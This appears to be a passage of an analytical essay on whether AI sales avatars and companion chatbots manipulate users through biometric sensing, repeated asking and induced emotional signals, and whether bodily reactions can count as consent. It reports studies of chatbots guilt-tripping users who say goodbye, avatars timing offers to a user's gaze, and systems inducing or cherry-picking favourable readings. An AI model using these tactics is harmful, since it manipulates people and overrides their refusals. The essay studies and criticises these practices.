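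In each of these cases, the seller still needs the user to say "yes". The remaining method skips that step. The system detects that the user's heart sped up and their eyes lingered, treats the "no" as mere politeness, and records them as interested or starts the subscription. A rule that a bodily reaction never counts as agreement would rule out only this method, because the others use the reaction as feedback, not as consent.

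### What persistence achieves without sensors

None of the gaze, headset or mimicry experiments tested a biometric loop on people who had already refused something. Participants argued with Wei and colleagues' chatbot, but it never pressed them to accept an offer they had declined. The closest evidence comes from websites and apps that respond to clicks and words.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested "dark patterns", which they define as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their actual preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions. They offered American adults an identity-theft protection service. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the milder designs doubled the likelihood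 of signing up, and the aggressive ones roughly quadrupled it.

Many of these participants signed up by accident. A seller may not care whether a customer gave in or misread a button, but only the customer who gave in has changed their answer. The experiment also combined several tricks, so the overall figures don't isolate the effect of repeated asking.

Strahilevitz later worked with Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra on an experiment that tested repeated asking separately. They built an imitation of Netflix and recruited more than 1,700 people to sign up as testers and make six privacy choices in the process. Some participants faced "nagging", which the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive* describes as prompting users repeatedly after they have declined. Others faced different designs, such as extra clicks for anyone who wanted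 more privacy. Nagging on its own led people to give up more data.

The researchers also told half of the participants to protect their privacy as much as they could. This helped somewhat, but dark patterns still got many of them to share data. When a shopper gives in at the third request, the seller can claim that they wanted the product all along. That excuse doesn't work here, because these participants had a known goal and sharing their data went against it. They had little to lose, though, because the streaming service was only a test. Someone guarding their own bank account would probably try harder.

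### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Saying goodbye to a companion app, which offers friendship or romance with a chatbot, is another kind of refusal. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps and classified the replies. They describe these as "1,200 real farewells" in their abstract, but only the apps' replies were real. The language model GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the researchers drew the goodbyes from a prepared list. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Companion chatbots don't have to use these tactics, since the sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did.

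De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to test whether the tactics keep people talking. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then sent a goodbye as instructed. Jessie answered with one of six replies, and participants could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table gives the share who expressed discomfort or pushed back, among a sample of participants who wrote at least one more message.

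| Jessie's reply | Average further messages | Average extra seconds | Negative reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | Not measured |
| A plea not to leave, because Jessie exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 20.8% |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 6.4% |
| A complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 1.46 | 55 | 10.9% |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 | 32.6% |
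| A promise of "one more thing" before they go | 3.60 | 98 | 4.1% |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and provoked the fewest negative reactions. Curiosity explained why people stayed after this tactic, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed after any of them. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, because people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. Some people were just polite, like the participant who answered "You have been more than enough" after Jessie begged them to stay.

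Ordinary conversational habits probably explain part of the difference. "Goodbye and take care" ends a chat, while people who hear there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is. A neutral question, such as whether the chat had worked properly, would have been a fairer comparison. The participants also hadn't chosen to leave, and staying an extra minute barely inconvenienced them.

Of the people in the coded sample, 75.4% said again that they were leaving, so staying longer is not the same as giving in. An app that earns money from attention still profits from those extra messages. A shop gains nothing from a customer who politely repeats "no" for a minute and a half, except that its avatar gets another chance to ask. The promise of "one more thing" works rather like the smaller request, since a person who has refused to stay may still agree to hear one more sentence.

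Jessie needed no sensors to choose the moment, because the goodbye signaled it. To find out what sensors would add, researchers could run the swapped-signal comparison on people who had declined an offer, varying only the timing of the second request.

### The diner who gave up veal

Falandays and colleagues give an example of a refusal that fails without anyone arguing against it. A woman has given up veal on moral grounds, although veal parmigiana is her favourite dish. At an Italian restaurant, she means to order the chicken but looks back and forth between it and the veal. The waiter asks for her order after she has been looking at the veal for about a second, and she orders the veal. If he had come a second or two later, she might have settled on the chicken.

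As in the gaze experiments, the waiter's timing is likely to matter only if she wants the two dishes about equally. Even then, most diners would probably order the same dish no matter when he came.

This waiter came by chance, and no one would call him manipulative. Suppose instead that the diner wears smart glasses and an avatar takes her order. (The short film *Privacy Lost*, which Rosenberg helped to make, shows a family in such a restaurant, where the avatars tailor their upselling to each diner.) The restaurant makes more money on the veal, so the avatar waits until her eyes rest on it and then asks the same question. She hears the same words at the same moment, but now someone has chosen the timing to sell her the dish she had decided against.

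### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes deliberate influence manipulative. On one view, manipulation is hidden influence, which works because its target doesn't notice it. The avatar fits this view well, since the diner thinks it asked at an ordinary moment, just as participants in the gaze experiments never connected the timing of the prompt to the eye tracker. Open pressure fits the view less well. Jessie hides nothing when she forbids the user to leave, yet De Freitas and colleagues classify her reply as manipulation. A defender of the view could call the reply coercion, or attempted coercion, and keep the word "manipulation" for covert methods.

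Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. On this account, a well-timed question is manipulative because it gives the diner nothing new to weigh, unlike an honest argument about, say, better conditions on the farm that supplies the veal. But candles and soft music also give her nothing to weigh, and few people feel manipulated by them. The account also fails to count the selective use of true facts as manipulation. If the avatar has five true facts in favour of veal and mentions the one that makes her pulse jump, it engages her reason, but it chooses that fact for its effect on her rather than its importance.

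A third account defines manipulation as picking whatever method works, without caring whether it helps the other person see what they have reason to do. Software doesn't care about anything, so the account has to apply to the people who set its objective. If they reward the avatar only for selling veal, it will use whichever reasons sell best, good or bad. On this account, much ordinary advertising is also manipulative. The account's supporters can accept that and add that manipulation is often too mild to worry about.

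All three accounts condemn the avatar that secretly times its question to sell veal, but they come apart when the details change.

| What the avatar does | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reason? | Careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times its question to sell the veal and keeps this secret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same, with a notice on the menu explaining the method | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
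| Secretly uses her pulse to choose which true fact about veal to mention | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asks when she looks at the chicken, because she set it to help her avoid veal | No | Yes | No |

It is unclear whether the notice is enough, because knowing that a method exists is different from noticing it at work, as Wei and colleagues' participants found with the sensors. The answer affects what a regulator should demand. A clear enough warning would fix the problem if the influence is wrong because it is secret, but if it is wrong because it is careless, the restaurant would have to change what it rewards the avatar for.

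The diner who sets her own glasses to steer her towards chicken is a serious problem for the view that manipulation bypasses reason. The glasses use the same timing trick, but she chose it to help her keep a resolution she had thought about. The carelessness account handles her case better, because it makes the judgment depend on why someone chose the method as well as how it works.

It also gives a test for a second request in the virtual shop. A refusal is evidence about what the user wants, so before asking again, a seller who takes it seriously needs some reason to think that it no longer holds or that the user misunderstood the offer. A lower price or a correction to the terms could be such a reason, but wider pupils are not, because they give the user no new grounds for saying "yes". Many real cases will be mixed. For example, a discount is a good reason to reconsider, but a seller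 who holds it back until the user is flustered has timed it for some purpose other than giving the user that reason.

Recording a person's "no" as insincere may not be manipulation, because manipulation works by changing what a person decides, and here the system ignores the decision instead. This is closer to forging a signature, although a company might claim that the person's bodily reaction was a kind of consent.

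### Salespeople read faces too

Hardly anyone minds when a waiter notices a diner glancing at the dessert trolley and wheels it over, so it is reasonable to ask why software shouldn't do the same. The comparison shows at most that reading a customer's face isn't wrong in itself. Hung (2021), in *Keeping Consumers in the Dark*, points out that salespeople used persuasion, coercion and even manipulation long before the internet. But this history doesn't excuse manipulation by software, because people also object to human sellers who won't take "no" for an answer.

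In a guest article for VentureBeat, Rosenberg argues that AI agents will make human sellers "look like amateurs". He says the agents may start with stored data about a customer's background and interests, whereas a human seller has to size up each new customer from scratch. A waiter also remembers his regulars, but they know him, and what he remembers usually stays in one restaurant. A platform could share a record of what wore someone down in one shop with every other shop that uses its software.

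Software can also keep asking without the drawbacks that discourage a person. A waiter who asks a table five times about dessert neglects the other tables and has to watch the diners get irritated. Companies can already spam people with marketing emails automatically, as Hung notes, and an avatar could repeat a request just as easily. Scale doesn't make any one conversation worse, but it makes small effects worth pursuing. A chain with millions of customers might study eye movements to gain two extra orders in a hundred, which no waiter would do.

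Sensors can also pick up reactions that a customer can't hide by keeping a straight face. Even a seller who reads these reactions badly would take away a defence that works against human sellers, and might also pester the wrong people.

Rosenberg's best point is that the encounter is one-sided. He writes that people can usually sense a human persuader's motives and honesty, but can learn nothing from an avatar's simulated smile. He overestimates how well people read each other, since human sellers deceive customers every day. Still, a waiter who pushes the veal may hesitate or look embarrassed, and the diner can see it. An avatar can watch the diner's pupils while she looks at a face designed to win her trust.

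## Can an involuntary reaction count as consent?

If a company started the subscription despite the user's "no, thank you", it might argue that the user's bodily reaction counted as consent. Whether this defence could ever work depends on what consent is.

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. A surgeon needs it before operating, and a shop needs it before charging a card. In the encyclopedia entry *Consent* (2021), Dougherty asks how informed, free and competent a person must be to give it. He also asks whether forming a mental attitude is enough or the person must do something outwardly. The answer to this second question determines what a heartbeat could contribute to consent.

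### A decision, an act, or both

*Permissive consent* (2016), by the philosopher Neil Manson, sets out three accounts of consent. One of them, mentalism, holds that consent is a mental act, and the paper lists Heidi Hurd, Larry Alexander and Douglas Husak among its defenders. In Alexander's version, people consent by deciding to waive their claim against someone else doing something, and telling the other person only informs them of that decision. Suppose a woman decides to let her neighbour pick apples from her tree but forgets to tell him. If he picks some, he behaves badly, since he doesn't know he is allowed to, but on this account he doesn't violate her rights. Hurtig also argues that there is good reason to accept a view of this kind.

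On another account, consent is a performative, meaning that people create it by expressing it, as they do with a promise. A nod or an opened door can be enough in the right setting. The hybrid account requires both a mental act and behaviour that signifies it. Many philosophers, including David Archard, Alan Wertheimer and Tom Dougherty, require some outward behaviour, though the line between the performative and hybrid accounts is blurred. The blog post *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019) summarises a survey by the philosopher Schnüriger, who thinks a performative account can already allow for a person's state of mind. For example, someone who signs a contract in a language they can't read may not have performed the act of consenting.

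Manson rejects all three accounts, but he also holds that people consent through behaviour of some kind. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (2022) notes that ordinary speech can't settle the dispute, because people use the word "consent" in several senses. The accounts still agree about most of what could happen in the virtual shop.

| What the user does | Mental act | Performative | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
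| Says "no" while feeling tempted | No consent | No consent | No consent |
| Says "no" after privately deciding to accept | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Presses "accept" by accident | No consent | Probably no consent | No consent |
| Says "yes" and means it | Consent | Consent | Consent |

The user's heart could be racing in any of these cases. On the performative and hybrid accounts, a racing heart can't be consent because it isn't something the user does to express agreement. Similarly, other people may learn a good deal from a blush, but the person isn't blushing in order to communicate.

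A reaction isn't a mental act of consent either. People make decisions for reasons, such as the cancellation terms, and can reconsider when someone gives them a better reason. An involuntary reaction, such as pupil dilation, isn't something they do for a reason. On the mental account, the reaction could at most be evidence that the user has made a decision.

An involuntary reaction would usually be poor evidence of consent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 users decline a subscription, but 20 of them have privately decided to take it and are declining only because, say, a disapproving friend is listening. If hearts race in 60% of those 20 and in 30% of the other 980, the system detects 306 racing hearts, only 12 of them in people who had decided to accept. A company that charged all 306 would have a record of agreement from 294 people who had not agreed.

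A better sensor might show more reliably that users want the subscription, but wanting something is not the same as agreeing to it. The diner who gave up veal still wants it but has decided not to eat it. People also agree to things they don't want, such as root-canal treatment.

### Responses during unwanted contact

The clearest evidence that a body can respond without the person's agreement comes from research on sexual arousal. Here "arousal" means a genital response or the feeling that may go with it, which is narrower than the general activation a headset detects. In a typical experiment, researchers show volunteers erotic material, measure their genital response and ask how aroused they feel. Across 132 studies published between 1969 and 2007, the average correlation between genital response and reported arousal was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women. Squaring these correlations shows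 that the two measures shared about 44% of their variation in men and 7% in women.

Part of the difference between the sexes may come from how researchers ran the experiments. In the 13 studies that tested both sexes under much the same conditions, the correlation was 0.66 for men and 0.44 for women. Even the higher correlation is only between a physical response and a feeling of arousal, neither of which is a decision. Researchers have also tried pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance as measures of sexual arousal, but these are less specific to it than genital measures, at least in men.

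Some survivors of sexual assault report a physical response during the assault. Levin and van Berlo reviewed the evidence in 2004 and concluded that a response, even orgasm, "does not permit the conclusion that the subjects consented". *Sexual Arousal Is Not a Reliable Sign of Sexual Desire* (2021) says their review estimated that this happens in about 4 to 5% of cases, and that it relied heavily on anecdotes and clinical reports.

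Vandervoort, Liosatos and colleagues screened 13,894 articles and reports for *Victim Sexual Arousal During Nonconsensual Sex* (2024) and found only nine publications with relevant data, covering 136 men and 250 women. These confirmed that physical responses occur in both sexes, but the methods varied too much for the team to say how often. The earlier estimate of 4 to 5% is therefore unreliable.

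Katie Gotch (2014), writing for the Association for the Treatment of Sexual Abusers, says that some perpetrators cite a victim's arousal as evidence of consent. She recommends explaining to perpetrators and survivors in treatment that arousal is neither consent nor enjoyment.

The psychologists Meredith Chivers and Lori Brotto, quoted in the 2021 article, note that women in laboratory studies can have genital responses to depictions of sexual assault while reporting no feeling of arousal. Trusting the body over the women's own reports would lead to the false conclusion that they desire what they are watching. An unwanted subscription is far less harmful than an assault, but the company in the virtual shop makes the same mistake when it treats a reaction to an offer as acceptance.

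### When words are not enough

Words can mislead too. People say they are fine when they are in pain, and sign for loans because a relative is pressuring them. Others cannot speak at all. Nurses judge a newborn's pain from signs such as crying, facial movement and heart rate, and it would be cruel to ignore these signs.

*Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026), a philosophy thesis from Leiden University, is mostly critical of emotion-recognition technology but gives residential dementia care as an example of a possible benefit. A reliable system could detect growing distress in people who can no longer dependably say that they are in pain or afraid, so that staff could comfort or treat them sooner. In its announcement of the thesis, Leiden University (2026) mentions other possible benefits, such as detecting neurological disorders earlier and helping people who find it hard to recognise emotions.

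The body does not consent in any of these cases. A sleeping baby with a steady pulse hasn't agreed to a vaccination. A parent agrees on the baby's behalf, and the baby's cries help the parent and the nurse decide what to do. A trembling hand may lead a careful bank clerk to ask whether the customer is signing the loan freely, but if the customer had refused to sign, no bodily reaction could have replaced the signature.

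Polite refusals give the company a better argument. In some places a guest declines food once or twice before accepting, and a host who took the first "no" literally would seem mean. Perhaps the user in the virtual shop also expects the avatar to ask again. But the host relies on a custom they both know, and he waits for the guest to accept instead of filling her plate because she looks hungry. An online shop has even less reason to guess, since a user who regrets saying "no" can come back and subscribe.

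### Why stopping is different from going on

The company needs the user's permission to start a subscription, but not to stop offering one. If the avatar backs off because the user seems upset, the user loses nothing, even if the reading was wrong. If it starts the subscription because the user seems keen, it spends money that only the user can authorise it to spend. Signs of distress may therefore be a reason to stop, but the company can't treat signs of interest as permission to go on.

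Someone might try to explain this asymmetry entirely by the costs of getting it wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the user does not agree, *H* the harm of going ahead without their agreement, and *C* the cost of stopping when they did agree. Stopping does less harm on average when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If going ahead wrongly is nine times as bad as stopping wrongly, the avatar should stop whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the user doesn't agree, so even a weak sign of distress can justify a pause. But by the same formula, the avatar should ignore a refusal once the sensor makes it more than 90% likely that the user is willing. Only requiring permission rules that out, because being confident that someone would accept is different from having their acceptance.

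The absence of visible distress isn't permission either. People can freeze involuntarily under extreme threat, and a camera used to detect resistance would then record very little. The 2021 article on arousal cites a survey of 298 women who had survived sexual assault, in which 70% reported significant levels of this freezing, known as tonic immobility.

Distress is a reason to stop, but other reasons can outweigh it. Stopping can sometimes do serious harm. A surgeon, for example, can't walk away halfway through an operation because the patient's heart rate has gone up.

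### The frightened patient

A patient asks for a vaccination but is terrified of needles. Her heart pounds, her palms sweat and she turns away. If distress always overruled a "yes", people with a severe fear of needles could not get vaccinated while awake, even when they had chosen to.

The nurse can instead treat the fear as a reason to pause and ask. If the patient says that she hates needles and wants to get it over with, the nurse can go ahead. If she says that her employer has threatened to sack her unless she has the injection, her first "yes" may not have been free. Her pulse might be identical in both cases, so the nurse can't tell them apart without asking. The nurse should probably ask only once, since asking five times would prolong the fear and suggest that the patient doesn't know her own mind.

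A patient's words can change whether she gets an injection even when her body's reaction stays the same. If she says "stop" as the needle comes near, the nurse stops, although the patient's heart was pounding just as hard when she said "yes". If she faints before answering, the nurse waits. A patient who declines the injection doesn't get it, even if the idea of being immune relaxes him.

### A sensor that never errs

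Critics of emotion recognition usually object that it makes mistakes, and companies can reply that better sensors will fix them. In her thesis, Prégent sets this dispute aside and asks what would follow if the technology worked as intended. In a related chapter, *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), she imagines a system that accurately recognises a wide range of emotions in real time and adjusts for differences between people and cultures. She acknowledges that nobody may ever build one.

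Prégent argues that greater accuracy alone would not justify using such a system, because people use emotional expressions for more than reporting how they feel. Someone may apologise, and be determined to make amends, while still feeling irritated. If a device shows the other person the label "irritation", the apology may fail even though it was sincere. A doctor who hides her worry to comfort a patient faces the same problem.

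A person can mean "no" while feeling tempted, and the temptation may be why they say it. Suppose a man who has given up gambling turns down a free bet. A perfect sensor would correctly detect how badly he wants it, but he already knows that and has decided not to act on the desire. If a system let the reading override his refusal, refusing would be least effective for the people who most need it to work.

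Suppose a more powerful sensor could detect decisions as well as feelings, and it showed that the user who said "no" had inwardly decided to accept. On the mental account of consent, the user has consented, and the company could start the subscription without violating their rights.

The case would be very unusual, though. Saying "no" is normally a decision too, so someone who decides to accept and then declines has probably changed their mind. The sensor would have to show that the decision to accept still stood while the user was refusing, as it might if they were lying to hide it from the disapproving friend.

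Philosophers who think consent requires an outward act must explain why the act still matters when the company can detect the decision directly. One argument for this performative account, which *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* links to Wertheimer, concerns whether people have access to the reasons that consent gives them. A perfect sensor would weaken this argument by giving the company that access. But the user couldn't tell what the company had detected, whereas both sides can hear a spoken answer. People also try out decisions in private before they commit. If each inner decision took effect at once, a user who decided to subscribe and changed their mind five minutes later would already owe the first month's fee.

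Knowing what someone would choose does not replace their choice. If a pollster could predict every ballot without error, the country would still have to hold the election, because a government gets its authority from votes. Doctors sometimes give an unconscious patient the treatment they think she would want, but they do this because she can't answer and waiting could kill her. That reason doesn't apply to the user in the virtual shop, who can answer and has already done so.

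The company could try to get permission earlier, by writing into its terms of service that a favourable reading counts as acceptance. Arrangements like this can be legitimate. Some people with diabetes wear a pump that adjusts their insulin according to their blood sugar. They don't choose each reading, but they consented to the doses when they chose the pump knowing how it works. The readings only determine when the pump delivers those doses.

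Prégent discusses the related question of whether people can validly consent to having their emotions monitored. She thinks informed, specific and revocable consent might justify a limited use, such as a check at airport security. She doubts that consent alone can justify monitoring that takes away a person's general ability to control what others learn about their feelings. The company's clause would take away something more basic, the ability to refuse, if it let a reading override a later "no". Unlike someone with an insulin pump, who can switch it off, the user in the shop would have to calm down before a refusal took effect.

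## Can a system produce the very signals it reads as agreement?

If a user's refusal takes effect only once they calm down, whatever keeps them excited also delays the refusal. In the virtual shop, the company largely controls how excited the user is because it controls everything they see and hear, including the avatar, which can raise the user's pulse as well as check it.

Apparent consent is a state that a system records as agreement although the user has not agreed. A system can produce it by triggering a bodily reaction unrelated to the proposal, for example with tense music. It can also lead the user to mistake such a reaction for a wish to buy. Or it can take many readings without provoking any reaction, and act on whichever one happens to look favourable. A designer could plan any of these methods, and a system might also learn them through training.

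### Reactions to something else

An induced signal is a reaction caused by the system or a third party rather than by the person's attitude to the proposal. Suppose the avatar shows the user a short thriller and brings up the subscription at the cliffhanger. The user's pulse rises because of the film. The avatar then smiles as it names the price, the user smiles back out of habit, and the face-reading software records the smile. If the scene darkens at the same moment, the user's pupils widen too. All three readings can look favourable even if the user has no opinion about the subscription.

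Coffee and warm rooms also disturb these readings, but at random moments, so their effects tend to cancel out over many sentences or customers. An induced signal arrives just when the avatar mentions the offer, so averaging makes it look more convincing. The company could run the same scene without the offer to find out how much of the rise the offer causes. If the pulse climbs just as much, the reading carries no information about the subscription.

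Gaze is probably the easiest signal to induce. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021) pooled 122 effect sizes from research on eye movements during decisions and found that visual factors, such as an option's prominence, position and size, influence where people look at least about as much as cognitive factors such as preferences do. A shop that makes its "accept" button large and bright and then records how long users look at it is partly measuring the effect of its own page layout.

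People tend to look where a face is looking, so an avatar can also direct attention with its eyes. *Visual attentional orienting by eye gaze* (2021), a meta-analysis of this effect, found no reliable difference between drawn, computer-generated and photographed faces. An avatar's glance towards the offer may therefore draw the user's eyes about as well as a human seller's would.

### A robot with orders to evoke an emotion

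Besides glances, a conversation can induce emotions. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people aged 22 to 90 talk with a small humanoid robot that used a language model to write what it said. They instructed the model to evoke a chosen emotion through its tone, wording and choice of subject, without ever naming the emotion. The model was to continue until it inferred that the person felt the emotion or until five exchanges had passed. Each person had two conversations of about five minutes.

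In the first conversation, the target was surprise for seven people, disgust for five, anger for three, sadness for two, happiness for two and fear for one. Their reports afterwards were scattered. The most common answer was attention (five people), followed by sadness and calmness (three each), and only one person reported disgust.

The second conversation was always meant to make people happy, and 12 of the 20 participants reported feeling happy afterwards, while the others felt calm, attentive or neutral. Nobody had reported happiness before the first conversation, but the experiment had no ordinary conversation for comparison. Five minutes of friendly talk about pets and parties might cheer most people up without any secret instruction. Some participants may also have said they were happy out of politeness.

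People were often wrong about what the robot was trying to do. In four conversations they mistook an attempt to evoke happiness for one to evoke fear, and in another four for one to evoke disgust. This could mean that the robot hid its aim well or that its attempts were clumsy. Some of its jokes felt forced, and people gave one-word answers or changed the subject.

The robot's sensors worked less well than its conversation. Its face-reading software matched people's own reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It labelled 25 of the 40 conversations "anger" or "disgust", probably because people look serious when they concentrate. A shop using this software to check for approval would have read its customers as disgusted even after improving their mood.

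A seller who needs only a favourable reading can change the software's output without changing the user's feeling. Dragut and colleagues also had a language model analyse what people said. It was right 45% of the time, and it sometimes classified the emotion in a story as the speaker's current mood. It could label someone who described an old fright as frightened, even if they now found it funny. The robot chose the subject, so it also influenced the words that the model analysed. A sales avatar could ask the user about a favourite holiday and record the cheerful answer as enthusiasm for the subscription.

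### Mistaking one feeling for another

In all of these cases, the user could still correct the system by explaining that the film caused the reaction. That becomes harder if the user also mistakes the cause of the reaction, which psychologists call misattribution of arousal. It requires a real bodily reaction, some uncertainty about its cause, and a plausible but wrong cause nearby.

The idea comes from an experiment that Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer published in 1962. They injected students with either epinephrine (adrenaline), which makes the heart pound, or a placebo. Each student then spent time with an actor who behaved either euphorically or angrily. Schachter and Singer theorized that an emotion consists of arousal plus a belief about its cause. Students with a pounding heart and no explanation for it should therefore take on the actor's mood more strongly than students given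 the placebo.

Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) points out that Schachter himself, writing with Ladd Wheeler in 1962, described the differences in his experiment with Singer as borderline at best. Schachter and Wheeler showed a funny film to people who had received epinephrine, a placebo or a sedative. Observers rated the epinephrine group as the most amused and the sedated group as the least, but the difference between epinephrine and placebo was not significant. *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, in the notes to Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, adds that later experiments could not replicate Schachter and Singer's result.

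Replication Index concludes that the theory never had any empirical support, which goes too far. In a later experiment, researchers adjusted the dose for each of 26 men, misled them about the symptoms and showed them film clips. The men who received epinephrine felt more fear during the frightening films than those who received saline, but no more anger during the infuriating ones. Exercise has also produced the effect. People who exercised and then waited before rating their mood gave more extreme ratings, in whichever direction the experimenters had nudged their thoughts beforehand, apparently because they were still aroused but no longer connected it with the exercise. A seller using this effect would have to leave a gap between the thriller and the offer, because users would attribute their arousal to the thriller if the offer came during the cliffhanger.

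The method could also backfire. In 1979, Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo repeated the euphoric half of the 1962 experiment and concluded that people usually interpret unexplained arousal as unpleasant. A user who feels agitated for no obvious reason while an avatar describes a subscription may decide that they dislike the avatar.

### The bridge

The best-known evidence for misattribution comes from a 1974 study of attraction. Dutton and Aron had a woman approach men on a high, swaying footbridge near Vancouver, ask them to write a short story about a picture, and offer them her phone number. Nine of the 18 men who took the number called her, compared with two of the 16 who took it on a low, solid bridge nearby. The stories from the high bridge also had more sexual content. Dutton and Aron proposed that the men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction.

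Men who choose to cross a frightening bridge may be bolder about phoning strangers. In a follow-up, Dutton and Aron tried to rule this out by comparing men a woman approached on the high bridge with men she approached some time after they had crossed it. The result still rests on small samples and has been difficult to repeat. Kenrick and colleagues (1979) ran four laboratory studies with frightening or unpleasant circumstances. In one, a male experimenter attached electrodes to a student's hand and told him the study was about first impressions. FORRT's *Some evidence for heightened sexual attraction under conditions of high anxiety*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records that none of the four found greater attraction. It lists no other attempts. A laboratory may be less frightening than a swaying bridge, so these failures don't prove that the original result was a fluke, but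 a company would be unwise to build a sales method on it.

Misattribution should also work in reverse, when people are given a harmless explanation for a feeling that would otherwise put them off. The avatar could tell a nervous customer that the headset makes everyone's heart race. *The role of information in attenuating behavioral responses* reports an experiment in which 80 students faced the threat of an electric shock. Those who had been told which symptoms of arousal to expect made less effort to avoid the shock, whether the researchers had blamed the symptoms on a noise or on the shock itself. In a second experiment, with 40 students, blaming the noise did not help when the noise was quiet. Neither experiment produced evidence of misattribution, and the paper concludes that believable information about what they would feel had made people calmer. The avatar's remark might therefore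 calm the customer even without changing what they thought was causing the feeling.

### A heartbeat on tape

A 1966 experiment by Stuart Valins suggested that the body might not have to react for heartbeat feedback to change what people like. He played men a recording that they took to be their own heartbeat while they looked at pictures of semi-nude women. The men liked pictures more when the recorded heartbeat changed speed, whether it sped up or slowed down. *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972), a replication and extension, describes Valins as holding that people only need to believe their heartbeat is changing, whether or not it is.

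Hearing one's heart apparently race may make it race, so the real heartbeat is hard to rule out as part of the explanation. The sound could also have made the men look harder at a picture to work out what had excited them. Either effect would help a seller. An avatar could tell a user that their pulse jumped when they saw the premium plan, with or without a real reading. Few users could check, because the company would own both the sensor and the display.

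The men in Valins's study had no strong views about the pictures they were judging and nothing to lose by their answers. But someone who has already turned down a monthly fee has a reason to doubt what the avatar says they feel.

### Showing one face for longer

A persuader can use people's gaze to influence what they like without any arousal. People tend to look more at the option they are about to choose, but this doesn't prove that looking produces liking. Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015) explain in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* that this bias would appear even if people's eyes moved at random. In the drift-diffusion model, a run of looks at one option usually tips the decision, so the last few looks before a choice tend to favour the chosen option. To find out whether looking has an effect of its own, researchers have to control where people look.

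In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), Shinsuke Shimojo's team controlled how long participants looked at each of two similarly attractive faces. A computer showed the faces in turn, one on the left for 900 milliseconds and the other on the right for 300, or the reverse. Participants followed the faces with their eyes, then chose the more attractive one. The team varied the number of repetitions and ran several control conditions.

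| What participants did | People | Chose the face they had seen for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the faces from side to side, 2 repetitions | 15 | 51.2% |
| The same, 6 repetitions | 15 | 59.0% |
| The same, 12 repetitions | 13 | 59.2% |
| Saw both faces in the centre of the screen, 6 repetitions | 10 | 45.8% |
| Kept their eyes on the centre while the faces changed sides, 6 repetitions | 10 | 49.8% |
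| Followed the faces but chose the rounder one, 6 repetitions | 10 | 51.8% |

After six or more repetitions, the extra viewing time shifted choices by about nine percentage points from an even split. Caltech's *The length of the gaze affects human preferences, new study shows* attributes this to active eye movement rather than exposure alone, because the effect appeared only when the faces changed sides and participants followed them. That conclusion relies on control groups of only ten people each.

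Other results are mostly smaller. Stewart and colleagues mention a shift of about 10% for snacks that people saw for three times as long as the alternative, a 5% shift for art photographs, and another experiment that found no shift. Japanese researchers who repeated Shimojo's procedure also found no overall preference for the face shown for longer in one of their experiments. In *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*, Morii and Sakagami (2015) removed both pictures just as a participant's eyes reached the one the researchers had picked. Their eight participants chose that picture 49.1% of the time, no better than chance. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* combined experiments that controlled viewing time and found that people chose the favoured option 54.1% of the time, a shift less than half the size of Shimojo's.

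The effect also depends on whether the alternative is visible. NOMIS Foundation's *Peripheral visual information affects choice* describes research in which looking at an option influenced choice about half as much when people could still see the other option out of the corner of their eye. A web page normally shows "accept" and "decline" together, but a headset can show one at a time.

A face's gaze can affect what people like as well as what they attend to. Bayliss and colleagues (2006) found that people preferred household objects that a face had looked towards, but arrows pointing at the objects did not have this effect. The avatar's glance could therefore make the user look at the offer and like it slightly more.

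Forcing people to look longer at one face changes their measured viewing time far more than their preference. In Shimojo's main conditions, everyone saw one face for three times as long as the other, but about 41% still preferred the face they saw less. A system that controlled what people looked at and then treated longer viewing as preference would be wrong for those 41%. Using the meta-analysis's figure, it would be wrong for 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

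### Sixty chances to be wrong

A system can also get a favourable reading without influencing the user, by checking often enough. Suppose the shop sets a threshold for each signal so that a user with no interest in the offer crosses it only 5% of the time. This is the false-positive rate. For a single reading it sounds acceptable. If the system takes *n* independent readings and acts on any one that crosses the threshold, the chance of at least one false "yes" is

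1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each independent reading has a 5% chance of falsely showing agreement, the chance of at least one false result is 64% after 20 readings and 95% after 60. An avatar that checks six signals after each of ten sentences takes 60 readings in a short pitch. The same calculation applies to a company that runs 20 trials of a useless product and advertises the one that seemed to work. Repeated requests also raise the chance of apparent agreement, but a user who hears the same request ten times can complain about it, while nobody notices the 60 measurements.

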